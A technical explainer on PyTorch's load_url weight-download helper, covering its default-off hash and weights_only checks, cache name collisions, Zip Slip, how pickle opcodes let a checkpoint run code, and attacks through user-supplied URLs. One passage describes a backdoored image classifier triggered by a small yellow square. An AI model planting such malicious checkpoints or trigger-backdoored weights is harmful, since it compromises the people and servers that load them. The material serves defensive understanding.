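# Loading Models from Remote URLs: load_url and the Risks of Untrusted Weights

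## What is a weights file, and why do programs fetch it from a web address?

A machine learning model consists of code that defines a series of calculations and the numbers used in them. Programmers write the code, which sets the model's architecture. Training produces the numbers, called weights, by adjusting them over many examples until most of the model's answers are right. Most people who use a model never train it, but install the code as an ordinary software package and download the weights as a file.

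PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library for Python, has a function called torch.utils.model_zoo.load_url (load_url for short) that downloads the file at a given web address and rebuilds its contents as objects in memory. By default, the function does not verify the file, and the usual file format can contain instructions that run on the computer that loads it.

### What the file holds

PyTorch stores weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A state dict is a dictionary that maps parameter names to these tensors. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) lists the names and sizes of the tensors in the state dict of a small image classifier. The first entry, conv1.weight, measures 6 × 3 × 5 × 5 because it holds six filters, each covering a five-by-five patch of the image in three colour channels. The next, conv1.bias, holds one number per filter.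 The ten entries contain 62,006 numbers in total. A state dict can also hold a few numbers that the model keeps but doesn't train directly, such as running averages.

A state dict does not contain the architecture, so a program must first build the model from its own copy of the code, then copy each tensor into the part of the model with the same name.

To save a state dict to disk, PyTorch has to convert objects in memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Rebuilding the objects from the bytes is deserialisation. PyTorch's save function serialises the state dict with pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, and writes it to a file called a checkpoint. Its load function reverses the process. Some checkpoints hold only weights, while others also hold what a programmer needs to resume training, such as the number of passes completed and the internal state of the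 optimiser (the routine that adjusts the weights). Inkawhich says these larger checkpoints are often two to three times the size of the model alone.

A weights file's name doesn't reliably indicate its contents. PyTorch users conventionally end it in .pt, .pth or .tar, but the save function accepts "dictionaries of all kinds of objects", and pickle writes them all in the same way. A pickle file can also refer to code by name. If a programmer saves a whole model object, for example, pickle records where to find the model's class but doesn't copy the class itself, so the file may fail to load after someone reorganises the code.

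### Why people download weights

Downloading a weights file lets a user skip the computation needed to train the model. For example, ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 25,557,032 weights, according to PyTorch's *resnet50* reference page. At four bytes each, they take up about 102 million bytes, nearly all of the 97.8 MB file (a megabyte here is 1,048,576 bytes). Classifying one photograph takes about 4.09 billion operations, according to the same page. Training repeats that work for more than a million labelled photographs in ImageNet, the public collection ResNet-50 was trained on, and adds the larger job of computing how to adjust each weight. It goes through the whole collection many times.

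Existing weights also save training for people who want a different model. For example, a programmer building a model to distinguish types of skin lesion can start from ResNet-50's weights and train further on a modest set of pictures. Even when only some of the old weights fit the new model, Inkawhich expects training to converge much faster than from scratch.

One reason to keep weights on a server instead of in the software package is their size. The code for ResNet-50 and its close relatives fits in one text file, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*. That file lists 17 sets of weights, which total about 3.4 GB, and few users need more than one set. Storing the weights separately from the code also lets the maintainers publish better weights for old code. ResNet-50 has two sets of weights with the same number of parameters. The model ranks the correct category first for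 76.13% of ImageNet test photographs with one set, and for 80.858% with the other, which comes from a newer training recipe.

People also share weights through model hubs, which are public sites for uploading and downloading models. The best known is Hugging Face, which says in *huggingface_hub v1.0* that its download library has "millions of users". Each file on a hub has a web address, so a function such as load_url can fetch it.

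### One line that loads a classifier

TorchVision, PyTorch's companion package for images, reduces the whole business to this:

```python
model = resnet50(weights="IMAGENET1K_V2")
```

The string names the newer set of weights. TorchVision looks it up in a list that ships with the package and finds a web address. It builds a ResNet-50 with random starting values, gets the state dict, and copies the trained numbers over the random ones. To get the state dict, the code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models._api* uses a single call to load_state_dict_from_url, the newer name of load_url. The download goes into a cache directory, as PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* explains, and later calls reuse the file.

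The file at that address is named resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth. The eight characters before the extension are the start of the file's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint computed from the file's bytes and normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing even one byte gives a different one. TorchVision calls the helper with a check enabled that compares these eight characters with the start of the downloaded file's hash. Programmers who call the helper directly have to turn this check on, because it is off by default.

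A person who types the line expects a working classifier that takes photographs and returns scores for 1,000 categories, with the top score right about four times in five. Most users would also expect the same line to give the same model next month. That is true of the named set above, but it may not be true of the alternative name DEFAULT, since PyTorch warns that the weights behind it may change from one version to the next. Users also expect, though hardly any would think to say so, that loading the file only fills in numbers. They have asked for data and have no reason to suppose that the request could start a program.

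### The family of helpers

PyTorch's *torch.utils.model_zoo* (2017) documents load_url under the note "Moved to torch.hub", so the function is now torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url, although the old name still works and plenty of code uses it. Under either name, it requires only the address. Setting check_hash turns on the hash comparison, and setting weights_only restricts what the file may contain. Both are off by default.

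The newer name, load_state_dict_from_url, is easy to confuse with torch.hub.load. torch.hub.load fetches a code repository from GitHub and imports it "as if it was installed", in the words of PyTorch's *torch.hub* documentation. A careful user can see that its purpose is to run someone else's code. load_state_dict_from_url fetches only the weights file, so its users are more likely to think of the download as inert. The two are often used together, because a repository's code can call load_state_dict_from_url to get its weights. PyTorch's sample code for people publishing models makes this call without turning on the hash comparison.

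Other libraries have similar helpers. MMEngine, the training library of the computer vision project OpenMMLab, documents a load_url with almost the same arguments and explanatory text as PyTorch's, but no weights_only option. PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu, has a function with PyTorch's newer name, and PaddlePaddle's *load_state_dict_from_url* page shows that the hash comparison is also off by default.

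ONNX, an open standard for moving models between libraries, also used to have a helper, onnx.hub.load. It took a model's name and fetched the model from the official collection or, as ONNX advertised, from "any git repository". Its maintainers removed it over a flaw that let a program silence the warnings about unofficial sources, according to an alert reproduced in GitHub's *chore(deps): update dependency onnx to v1.21.0 [security]* (2026). The flaw has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, NVD's *CVE-2026-28500*.

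### Who could supply a bad file

Several parties handle a weights file between the training run and the moment it is loaded into the user's computer memory. Five kinds of people could replace it with a bad one. The examples here are invented, though several are based on how the helper functions behave.

- The publisher. A research group posts a classifier that works as promised, in a file that also carries instructions to copy passwords from any machine that loads it.
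- The hijacker, who takes over the publisher's account or the server that hosts the file. A thief with a maintainer's stolen password replaces the checkpoint on a project's download page, and the address stays the same.
- The network attacker, who sits somewhere on the path between server and user. The operator of a hotel's wireless network answers a request for a checkpoint with a different file.
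- The URL supplier, who decides which address the program fetches. A customer of a website that evaluates models pastes in the address of a file that the customer built to attack the site.
- The folder attacker, another user who can write to the download folder. A colleague on a shared server saves a file there under the name that the program is about to look for.

The last case needs no download. According to PyTorch, if a file of the right name is already in the folder, the helper deserialises that file and returns the result. The default folder is inside the user's home directory, where other users normally cannot write. But the TORCH_HOME environment variable can move it, and if a team points the variable at a shared disk to avoid repeated downloads, any member with write access can put a file there for the others to load.

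How many of the five matter depends on the program. In the TorchVision line above, the address comes with the installed package, so nobody supplies it at the time of the call. MMEngine's loading function, shown in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmengine.runner.checkpoint*, accepts a local path or any web address, and it passes web addresses to load_url without requesting a hash comparison. It accepts encrypted HTTPS but also plain HTTP, which gives the network attacker an opportunity. The function also accepts short names for OpenMMLab's own models and looks up their addresses in a list. Entries in a local file, open_mmlab.json, override that list. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore act as the URL supplier, even if the program's author typed only the name of a familiar model.

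A defence against one of these attackers may not stop the others. HTTPS, for example, stops the network attacker because it lets the user's machine confirm which server it has reached and prevents anyone in between from altering the file. But a dishonest publisher or a hijacker can still serve a bad file over HTTPS, and a URL supplier can rent a server with a valid certificate for a few dollars. HTTPS also doesn't stop the folder attacker, who never uses the network.

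### Two kinds of harm

A bad file can hurt its user in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

A malicious weights file can run code while it loads. The attacker's code then has the same access as the loading program, which on a typical research machine includes the user's documents, the keys to other servers and perhaps a cloud account. The harm is done before the model is used. The file does not even have to contain a usable model, because a program normally detects missing or wrongly shaped tensors only when it copies the state dict into the architecture, after deserialisation has already run the attacker's code.

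The other danger is that a file containing only well-formed tensors can still hold numbers that make the model behave badly. For example, someone could train a classifier that screens uploaded pictures for a website to work well in general but pass any picture with a small yellow square in one corner. No foreign code would run on the website's server, and the damage would come later, through the model's answers. An accuracy test on ordinary photographs would probably miss the fault, because they lack the square.

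Inspecting the file would not help much either. The two official sets of ResNet-50 weights have the same number of parameters, work with the same code, and differ in file size by about a hundredth of a megabyte, yet their accuracy differs by almost five percentage points. A model's behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, some 25 million in this case, and no one can predict it from the names and shapes of the tensors.

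The weights_only option addresses only the first harm. According to the PyTorch page, when the option is on, "only weights will be loaded and no complex pickled objects", and the page recommends it for untrusted sources. The classifier with the yellow square would still load without an error, because its file contains only weights.

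## What does load_url check before it loads a file?

With check_hash and weights_only both off, as they are by default, load_url checks only whether a file of the right name is already on the disk. The function is short. Debian's *hub.py*, the copy of the PyTorch 2.6.0 code that the Linux distribution Debian ships, shows every line of it, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* has the same function with the same defaults. Put into plain words, the steps are:

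```
name = last part of the URL's path (or file_name, if the caller gave one)
path = cache folder + name

if there is no file at path:
    if check_hash is True, look for hash digits in name
    download the file
    if there were digits, compare them with the file's hash
    save the file at path

if the file is a zip archive with exactly one entry:
    unpack it into the cache folder and use the unpacked file

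call torch.load on the file, passing on the value of weights_only
```

The hash comparison belongs to the download step, so a file that is already in the cache folder never goes through it.

### Finding the file

load_url names the file after whatever follows the last slash in the web address's path. For the newer ResNet-50 weights, this gives resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth. load_url ignores the server's name and anything after a question mark, so addresses ending in download?id=7 and download?id=8 both produce the name "download", even if they lead to different models.

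The function then looks for that name in the cache folder. On Linux the default is .cache/torch/hub/checkpoints inside the user's home directory, and a caller can choose another folder with the model_dir argument. If the file is there, load_url doesn't contact the server, so it can't detect whether the publisher has since replaced the file. It also keeps no record of which address the cached copy came from.

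Keeping only the last part of the path also prevents a web address full of slashes and dots from making the function save a download outside the cache folder. The function doesn't trim the file_name argument this way, so a program that fills it in from a user's input could write a file somewhere its author never intended.

### Two addresses, one cached file

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two classifiers for skin lesions. One hospital publishes its weights at north.example/skin/model.pth, and another at south.example/lesions/model.pth. The researcher's script calls load_url on the first address, tests the model, then calls load_url on the second and tests again.

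On the first call, the cache folder has no model.pth, so the function downloads the file, saves it and loads it. On the second call, it finds model.pth and returns the first hospital's weights again. It gives no error message, and the only clue is that the "Downloading" line, which it prints before each download, appears once instead of twice. If the two hospitals used different architectures, the script will probably fail when it tries to copy the tensors into the second model. If they used the same architecture, the script runs without error, and the researcher reports that the two classifiers are equally accurate.

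The same behaviour is more serious when someone wants to plant a file. TorchVision turns on the hash comparison when it fetches ResNet-50. Suppose another program on the same account has already used load_url, with the default settings, to download a file from an unknown server, and that the address also ended in resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth. That file is now in the cache folder under the official name. When TorchVision requests its weights, load_url finds the file, skips both the download and the comparison, and loads whatever the unknown server sent. TorchVision's precaution works only if every other program that writes to the folder is careful too.

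This can also happen without an attacker. If a programmer adds check_hash=True to an old script, load_url won't check the hash on a machine where the script has run before, because the file is already cached. The programmer has to delete the cached copy for the check to run.

If a hijacker takes over a download page, the cache protects users who fetched the file before the hijack, for as long as they keep that copy. But users who fetched it during the hijack will go on loading the bad copy from the cache even after the publisher has cleaned up the server.

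According to PyTorch, including part of the hash in the file name serves both to verify the contents and "to ensure unique names". Two different files named this way will almost never share a name by accident. But the many files called model.pth can still clash, and someone can copy an official name on purpose. Using a separate model_dir for each source avoids both problems.

### The download and the hash comparison

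If the file isn't in the cache folder, load_url requests it from the URL. It has no list of approved servers and doesn't require HTTPS. By contrast, torch.hub.load, which runs code from a repository, keeps a list of trusted repositories.

The function reads the response in 131,072-byte pieces and writes them to a temporary file with a random name ending in .partial. When the download is complete, it moves the temporary file to its final name. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to stop a broken download from replacing a working checkpoint.

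That protection can miss a truncated download. Servers usually send a file's size before the file itself, but load_url uses the size only for the progress bar and doesn't check it against the number of bytes received. If the connection closes early and Python raises no error, the function treats the truncated file as complete and moves it into place. Every later call then tries to load the damaged file from the cache and fails until someone deletes it. A hash comparison would catch this, so it's useful even to people who aren't worried about attackers.

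When check_hash is True, load_url searches the file name for a hyphen, then some hexadecimal digits, then a dot. It computes the SHA-256 hash as the file downloads and compares the start of the hash with those digits. If they differ, it raises an error and deletes the temporary file. This happens before deserialisation, so a file that fails the comparison cannot run code. What a match proves depends on where the digits came from.

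The search for digits can go wrong in ways that a caller might not expect:

- If the name contains no digits in the right place, the function skips the comparison and gives no warning. A call with check_hash=True on an address ending in model.pth loads the file unchecked.
- The function searches the name it will use on disk. PyTorch's documentation tells publishers to put the digits in the web address, but a caller who also sets file_name="resnet50.pth" replaces that name with one that has no digits, and so turns the comparison off.
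- The documentation asks for eight or more digits, while the code accepts any number and takes the first match. In classifier-1.0-11ad3fa6.pth, the first match is the 1 of the version number. The function then compares a single digit, and one file in sixteen would pass by luck.
- A name such as resnet-50.pth causes the opposite trouble. The function reads 50 as the start of a hash and rejects nearly every file, including the right one.

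The second of these quirks makes it possible to check a file against its full hash, whatever the file is called on the server. A programmer who has the full hash from a trustworthy source can set file_name to a name containing all 64 digits and turn on check_hash.

### How the check became optional

The hash comparison used to be compulsory, because load_url had no argument to turn it off. PyTorch's documentation page for the function dates from January 2017, and Android's source repository contains an early version. Its three arguments were the address, the folder, and a setting for which device should hold the tensors.

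The early function was also stricter about file names. If it found no digits in the name, it stopped with a Python error before downloading anything, so it worked only for files whose publishers had followed the naming convention. But it already loaded cached files without checking them, so the comparison covered only new downloads.

By version 1.5.1, released in June 2020, the function had moved to torch.hub and gained the check_hash argument, which defaulted to False. PyTorch's documentation for that version describes the argument but doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is convenience, since many researchers post files under names like model.pth, which the old function couldn't fetch.

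That would explain why PyTorch dropped the requirement, but it doesn't fully explain why the default became False. In the 2.6.0 code, a call with check_hash=True accepts a name without digits, so PyTorch could have left the comparison on for every file that has a hash in its name and still let people download the rest. Some files with names like resnet-50.pth would have failed the check, because the digits there mean something else.

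The change also affected scripts that nobody had edited. Suppose a script written for the early version loaded a properly named file with no extra arguments. The early version of load_url checked that download, but after an upgrade, the same code downloaded the file without checking it.

### Unpacking old zip files

After downloading the file, load_url checks whether it is a zip archive with exactly one entry. If so, it unpacks the archive into the cache folder and loads the file inside. This check is left over from before version 1.6, when PyTorch's save function didn't produce zip archives and some people compressed their checkpoints by hand before posting them. Since 1.6, the save function has written zip archives by default, but these normally have several entries and go straight to torch.load. The documentation's statement that load_url decompresses zip files automatically is therefore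 true only of single-entry archives. A comment in the code says that PyTorch should remove the feature, and using it triggers a warning.

Unpacking an archive from a stranger is risky even if the weights inside are safe. A zip archive stores a name for each entry, which can include folders, and two dots in a name mean "the folder above". If the cache folder is /home/ana/.cache/torch/hub/checkpoints, an entry named ../../../../settings.txt points to /home/ana/settings.txt. A program that follows such names without checking them lets the maker of the archive create or replace any file the program can write, possibly including files that the computer later runs. Security researchers call this attack Zip Slip.

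TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, had this flaw. According to PyUp's *Safety vulnerability ID*, someone could upload an archive, and TorchServe would extract the files to any location its permissions allowed. The flaw affected releases from 0.1.0 until 0.9.0, which fixed it by validating the paths in an archive before extracting the files.

In version 2.6.0, load_url had no path check of its own. More recent PyTorch source code adds one, which works through the entries of the archive and raises an error if a name

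- begins with a slash or backslash,
- begins with a Windows drive letter and a colon,
- contains two dots as one of its parts, or
- leads, once the computer has worked out the full path, to a place outside the target folder.

The last test catches tricks the others miss, such as a link inside the cache folder that points outside it. PyTorch uses the same test when torch.hub.load unpacks a repository.

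The old code may have been less dangerous than the TorchServe case suggests. Python's zip module removes leading slashes and double dots from file names as it extracts, so the simple form of the attack would probably have failed. But the old code used the original name, not the cleaned one, to find the file to load, so it could unpack a file in one place and look for it in another, outside the cache folder. The new check prevents this by rejecting the archive before writing any files.

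The check controls only where the unpacked file goes. An entry with an ordinary name still passes, and if the cache folder already holds a file with that name, the new one overwrites it. This is another reason to give untrusted downloads their own folder. The check also doesn't inspect the file's contents, and the file goes to torch.load like any other.

### The call to torch.load

The last step, torch.load, deserialises the file. The weights_only argument largely determines whether a malicious file can run code at this point. When it's True, torch.load uses restricted unpickling, which permits only listed classes and functions. When it's False, torch.load uses Python's ordinary pickle module.

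For years, torch.load's `weights_only` argument defaulted to False. PyTorch began warning of a change in version 2.4 and made True the default in 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, the developer mikaylagawarecki explains that pickle is "inherently unsafe" because a file can import and execute functions chosen by whoever made it. The post cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, attacked training runs on a large cluster, partly by planting malicious code in checkpoints. In announcing version 2.6, PyTorch called the new default "an important security improvement".

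The safer default that torch.load adopted in version 2.6 doesn't protect callers of load_url. A default applies only when the caller omits the argument, and load_url always passes weights_only to torch.load. Its own weights_only argument defaults to False, so a caller who supplies only the URL gets unrestricted pickle loading, just as in earlier versions.

| PyTorch version | load_url compares a download's hash | load_url restricts contents | torch.load restricts contents |
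|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Always | Never | Never |
| 1.5.1 | Only if asked | Never | Never |
| 2.6.0 | Only if asked | Only if asked | By default |
| 2.12 | Only if asked | Only if asked | By default |

PyTorch's sample code for people who publish models leaves the hash comparison off and doesn't mention weights_only. The version 2.1 sample opens a checkpoint stored in the repository with torch.load and downloads one stored elsewhere with load_state_dict_from_url. When this code runs on version 2.6 or later, the weights_only restriction applies to the local file but not to the downloaded one.

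Users of load_url were also unlikely to hear about any of this. The warnings that began in 2.4 were for calls to torch.load that left out weights_only, and load_url's call includes it. TorchFix, the tool mikaylagawarecki recommends for finding risky code, would probably not flag that line either, because it looks for calls that don't set the argument explicitly.

Neither the forum post nor the 2.6 announcement mentions the URL helper, so they don't explain why its default stayed the same. PyTorch may have overlooked it, or may have wanted to avoid breaking old downloads. According to mikaylagawarecki, under the new torch.load default, checkpoints that contain a whole model object fail to load unless the caller sets weights_only=False, and those with NumPy arrays (a common Python format for numerical data) or certain special tensors need the user to approve extra classes. Many of the files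 that people fetch with load_url are old. The example file in the function's documentation, a set of weights for the small classifier ResNet-18, is in PyTorch's earliest format, a tar archive, and a comment in the code describes the file as "widely used".

A plain state dict in a current format should load just the same with weights_only=True. PyTorch's own tests, which Debian's *test_hub.py* reproduces, load a small example file with and without the restriction and check that the numbers are the same; a comment labels the restricted call "safe". Unlike the hash comparison, the restriction also applies to cached files, because load_url calls torch.load on those too. In the earlier example, where a file from an unknown server had taken the official name of the ResNet-50 weights, weights_only=True would still have limited what the file could do.

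PyTorch's documentation for version 2.12 still lists check_hash=False and weights_only=False. The newest release is 2.15, from 28 October 2026. PyTorch (2026) introduces it with a list of its main changes, which concern communication between GPUs, faster arithmetic and support for more kinds of hardware. None of them involves torch.hub. But the release contains 3,117 separate code changes, and a new default for one argument could easily be missing from a list of highlights. Anyone who needs to know what their own copy does can ask Python to print the function's arguments and defaults:

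```python
import inspect, torch
print(inspect.signature(torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url))
```

If the output includes "weights_only: bool = False", a call that gives only the address will load the file without restriction.

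## How can a file of weights run code?

Without the weights_only restriction, torch.load reads a checkpoint with Python's pickle module, and a pickle is a program. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a series of instructions for a "virtual pickle machine", a small interpreter that comes with the language. Loading a pickle runs those instructions. One of them calls a Python function, and the file specifies the function and its arguments.

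### A pickle that builds a date

The pickle machine keeps objects in two places, a stack and a memo. Most instructions put an object on top of the stack or take one off. The memo has numbered slots for objects that later instructions will use again. If a list contains the same object twice, for example, the memo lets Python rebuild it once and refer to it twice, instead of making two copies. The machine runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches the STOP instruction, and the object then on top of the stack is the result.

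The pickle below is 35 bytes long and builds the date 5 December 2026. Python's disassembler, a tool that lists a pickle's instructions, shows it like this, with each instruction's position in the file on the left:

```
    0: c    GLOBAL     'datetime date'
   15: (    MARK
   16: I        INT        2026
   22: I        INT        12
   26: I        INT        5
   29: t        TUPLE      (MARK at 15)
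   30: R    REDUCE
   31: p    PUT        0
   34: .    STOP
```

The stack changes as follows, with its top on the right:

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the datetime module and finds date in it | date |
| MARK | Adds a marker | date, marker |
| INT (three times) | Adds the numbers | date, marker, 2026, 12, 5 |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group | date, (2026, 12, 5) |
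| REDUCE | Calls date(2026, 12, 5) | 5 December 2026 |
| PUT | Also stores the result in slot 0 of the memo | 5 December 2026 |
| STOP | Returns the top object | empty |

GLOBAL and REDUCE are the two pickle instructions that matter for security. GLOBAL reads the name of a module and the name of something inside it from the file. If the program hasn't imported that module yet, Python imports it, which runs the module's start-up code. REDUCE then calls whatever GLOBAL looked up. The ordinary pickle module doesn't check that the function is a sensible one for building data.

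Python's *pickle* documentation includes an example with almost the same instructions as the date pickle. The main difference is that the example names a function that passes commands to the operating system and gives it a command that prints "hello world". Loading the example prints those words and returns 0, the operating system's code for success.

The pickle machine is otherwise very limited, with no loops, no arithmetic and no way to test a condition. It also can't define functions, which is the only sense in which the comments in Python's source are right that it lacks function calls. These limits give no protection, because a single REDUCE can call a Python function that isn't bound by them.

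### Why pickle needs to call functions

Pickle has dedicated instructions for numbers, strings, lists and other common types, but it can't have one for every new type that Python programmers define. It can rebuild many objects by creating an empty object of the right class and filling in its saved attributes, but others need more work.

The Python documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line and remembers its place. Pickle can't store an open file, so the object saves the file's name and the number of lines it has read. Loading this harmless pickle therefore runs the class's own code, which reopens the file on the user's disk and reads forward to the same place. A reader saved after line two continues with line three.

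A class can define a method called `__reduce__` to control how pickle saves its objects. When someone saves an object, pickle calls this method, which usually returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, followed by a REDUCE instruction. When someone loads the file, Python calls the function with those arguments and uses the result as the rebuilt object.

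The method runs only when someone saves the object. The loading machine doesn't receive the method or need a copy of the class that defined it. It receives only the name and the arguments, which don't show whether they came from a legitimate class, a class written to cause harm, or someone who typed the bytes by hand.

Pickle stores a function's name but not its code, according to the documentation. An attacker's own functions don't exist on users' machines, but the attacker can name a function that comes with Python and runs text passed to it as an argument. One such function passes the text to the operating system as a command, and another evaluates it as Python code. The attacker puts the harmful command or code in the argument, which pickle handles as an ordinary string.

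Loading even plain data can require a function call. Python's tests for the pickle disassembler save a list that contains the bytes "abc". Older versions of the pickle format have no instruction for a bytes object, so the pickle stores "abc" as text, with instructions to import a function named encode and call it to turn the text into bytes.

Python once tried to limit these calls. In version 2.2 and earlier, REDUCE could call a function only if a programmer had marked it as safe for unpickling. Version 2.3 removed this check in 2003. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to show that loading untrusted pickles was safe, and "there isn't a use case that warrants the expense" of doing one. PyTorch's load_url, which applies pickle to files from the web, appeared more than a decade later. To keep old files readable, Python never removes a pickle instruction,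 which makes it hard to remove the ability to call functions now.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

Most of a checkpoint consists of plain numbers. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the layout of the current zip format, which is uncompressed. For the small image classifier with ten tensors and 62,006 numbers, it would look like this:

```
classifier.pth
├── data.pkl     the pickle: names, shapes and rebuilding instructions
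├── byteorder    the order of the bytes within each number
├── data/
│   ├── 0        450 numbers, for conv1.weight
│   ├── 1        6 numbers, for conv1.bias
│   └── ...      up to 9
└── version      a version number for the format
```

The entries in the data folder, called storages, each hold a row of raw numbers with no names, shapes or instructions. At four bytes per number, storage 0 takes up 1,800 bytes, and all ten storages take up about 248,000. PyTorch copies these bytes into memory without interpreting them as a pickle, so an attacker who wants to run code through this format has to put the instructions in data.pkl.

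When the save function reaches a storage, it writes a short label into the pickle in place of the numbers. The label for the first storage gives the type of number, the name "0", the device that held the numbers (such as the main processor), and the count, 450. During loading, a pickle instruction passes the label to a PyTorch function, which fetches the numbers from data/0. In Python, these labels are called persistent IDs, and any program that uses pickle can define its own.

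### How an honest checkpoint rebuilds a tensor

A storage isn't yet a tensor, because it has no shape. To make one, the pickle calls a function named `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, which appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torch._utils*. For conv1.weight, the instructions amount to this:

```
GLOBAL    torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2
MARK
    the label for data/0
    0                    position of the first number to use
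    (6, 3, 5, 5)         shape
    (75, 25, 5, 1)       stride
    False                whether to track the tensor for training
    empty OrderedDict    functions attached to the tensor
TUPLE
REDUCE
```

The stride is how many places to move along the storage for one step in each dimension. In this tensor, a five-by-five patch takes up 25 places, and a filter with three such patches takes up 75. The rebuilding function creates an empty tensor and connects it to the storage with this position, shape and stride. The last argument once held functions attached to the tensor. PyTorch no longer saves these, but keeps the argument so that old files still load.

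These are the instructions that built the date, with a different name and different arguments. The same instructions also create each OrderedDict, a standard Python dictionary that keeps its entries in order, because pickle has no dedicated instruction for it. The pickle imports OrderedDict once, keeps it in the memo, and calls it again for each empty OrderedDict it needs. The state dict is an OrderedDict too. Loading the ten tensors of this small classifier therefore involves more than twenty function calls.

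PyTorch separates tensors from their storages because several tensors can share one storage. In an example from the PyTorch documentation, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second holds the even numbers among them. The second tensor uses the first tensor's storage, starting at the second number and moving two places at a time. The checkpoint contains one storage and two sets of instructions for rebuilding the tensors, so the tensors still share storage after loading. If a program loads both and doubles the numbers in the second, the even numbers in the first change as well.

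A loader can't refuse GLOBAL and REDUCE, because every ordinary state dict uses them. A malicious checkpoint differs from a harmless one in the functions it calls. PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, the code behind the `weights_only` option, therefore keeps both instructions but only lets them import and call the rebuilding functions, OrderedDict and a few others.

With weights_only off, there is no such list. PyTorch 2.6.0 replaces pickle's method for looking up names, but only to recognise storage types and to redirect one module that has moved. The replacement passes every other name to Python's ordinary lookup, which will import any module installed on the machine.

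### Why checking the result comes too late

A careful programmer might try to protect a program by examining what load_url returns:

```python
state = torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url(url)

if set(state) != expected_names:
    raise ValueError("unexpected parameters")
```

The check is useful for catching the wrong model, but it does nothing against malicious code. Python finishes the first statement before it starts the second, and any function call in the pickle happens during the first. In version 2.6.0, torch.load handles a zip checkpoint in this order:

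1. It opens the archive and reads the byte order.
2. It reads data.pkl into memory.
3. It runs the pickle's instructions, fetching each storage when its label comes up.
4. It checks any sparse tensors, which store only the values that aren't zero, along with their positions.
5. It returns the result.

The malicious call would run in step 3, before PyTorch checks the tensors in step 4 and before the programmer's check, which can't begin until after step 5.

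Older checkpoints show the problem even more clearly. Before the zip layout, PyTorch wrote several pickles one after another in a single file. The first contains only a fixed number that identifies the file as a PyTorch checkpoint, and torch.load has to unpickle it to read the number. If someone renames an unrelated pickle to model.pth and posts it online, torch.load with weights_only off runs the whole pickle, compares the result with the expected number, and then stops with the message "Invalid magic number; corrupt file?" A user who sees this error might delete the file without realizing that any code in it has already run.

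An extra call is harder to notice when loading succeeds. The pickle machine's POP instruction discards the top object on the stack. Suppose a pickle begins by calling Python's print function with the word "hello", uses POP to discard the result, and continues with the instructions for the date. Loading it prints "hello" and returns the same date as before, 5 December 2026, with no trace of the extra call in the returned object.

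A checkpoint can behave in the same way. Someone could add a function call to the pickle in a ResNet-50 file without changing its 25 million weights. The state dict would have the right names and shapes, and the model would classify photographs as accurately as the original. A call like the one in the date pickle would add only about 30 bytes to about 98 MB of weights. The file's SHA-256 hash would change, but load_url compares hashes only if the caller asks.

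Checks made after loading also run in a program that the attacker's code may already have changed. Python lets code replace functions while a program is running, so a malicious call could swap the function that checks the names for one that always approves. A stricter check after loading therefore doesn't solve the problem.

It's possible to look at a pickle without running it. Python's *pickletools* documentation recommends the disassembler for files from untrusted sources, because it lists the instructions and doesn't execute them. For a zip checkpoint, a user can extract data.pkl with an ordinary zip program and then type:

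```
python -m pickletools data.pkl
```

The similar command `python -m pickle data.pkl` is dangerous here because it has to load the pickle to display the finished object. Even for a small classifier, the disassembler prints hundreds of lines, and the reader still has to decide whether each imported name belongs there.

### What the code can reach

Pickle runs any malicious code in the file inside the program that loads it, not in a separate, restricted environment, so the code has the same access as that program. It can generally do whatever the user could do by typing commands into the program.

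When a researcher loads a checkpoint on a university's shared server, any code in the file can send the researcher's documents and login keys elsewhere if the server allows outgoing connections. It can also start a second program that keeps running after the first one ends, or edit a settings file so that it runs again at the next login. It normally can't read other people's private files or change the operating system unless the researcher has administrator rights or the server has another flaw.

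The valuable data on a company's web server is often in memory. A program that classifies medical photographs for several clinics may hold the clinics' pictures, a database password, and a key to the company's cloud account. Code running in that program can read all of them, even if none is stored on disk. The damage can also spread through shared machines, as in the ByteDance intern's attack on a training cluster.

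The loading program's permissions therefore limit the damage the code can do. If the same checkpoint is loaded in a container (an isolated environment for running software) with no network access, no passwords and only one writable folder, the code has much less to steal and nowhere to send it. It can still waste computing time, damage files in that folder, or alter the weights the program returns.

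Python and PyTorch both warn their users about this. Python's documentation says, "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." It extends the warning to data that someone could have tampered with, which includes a file from an honest publisher whose server has been taken over. PyTorch's *torch.load* page says, "Never load data from an untrusted source."

In version 2.6.0, PyTorch warned that pickle was dangerous unless weights_only was True. The newer warning makes no exception for this restricted mode and refers readers to a list of that mode's limits. But the load_url documentation still recommends weights_only=True for files from untrusted sources.

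## What can go wrong when a user chooses the URL?

Suppose a company runs a website that evaluates image classifiers. A visitor pastes the address of a weights file into a form. The server downloads the file, copies the weights into a ResNet-50, tests the model on a set of photographs and reports its accuracy. Three lines do most of the work:

```python
url = request.form["model_url"]
state = torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url(url)
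model.load_state_dict(state)
```

Whoever fills in the form decides where the server sends its request. If the URL points to their own machine, they also decide what the server gets back.

### A file that runs code

In the simplest attack, the visitor puts a malicious pickle on an ordinary web server and pastes its address into the form. When load_url loads the file, the visitor's code runs on the company's server. The visitor doesn't have to disguise the address, steal a publisher's password, or intercept anyone's traffic.

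Other customers are at risk even if the company's server is unharmed. load_url names each cached file after the last part of its URL, so if one customer loads a model.pth, the next customer whose URL ends in model.pth gets the first customer's file.

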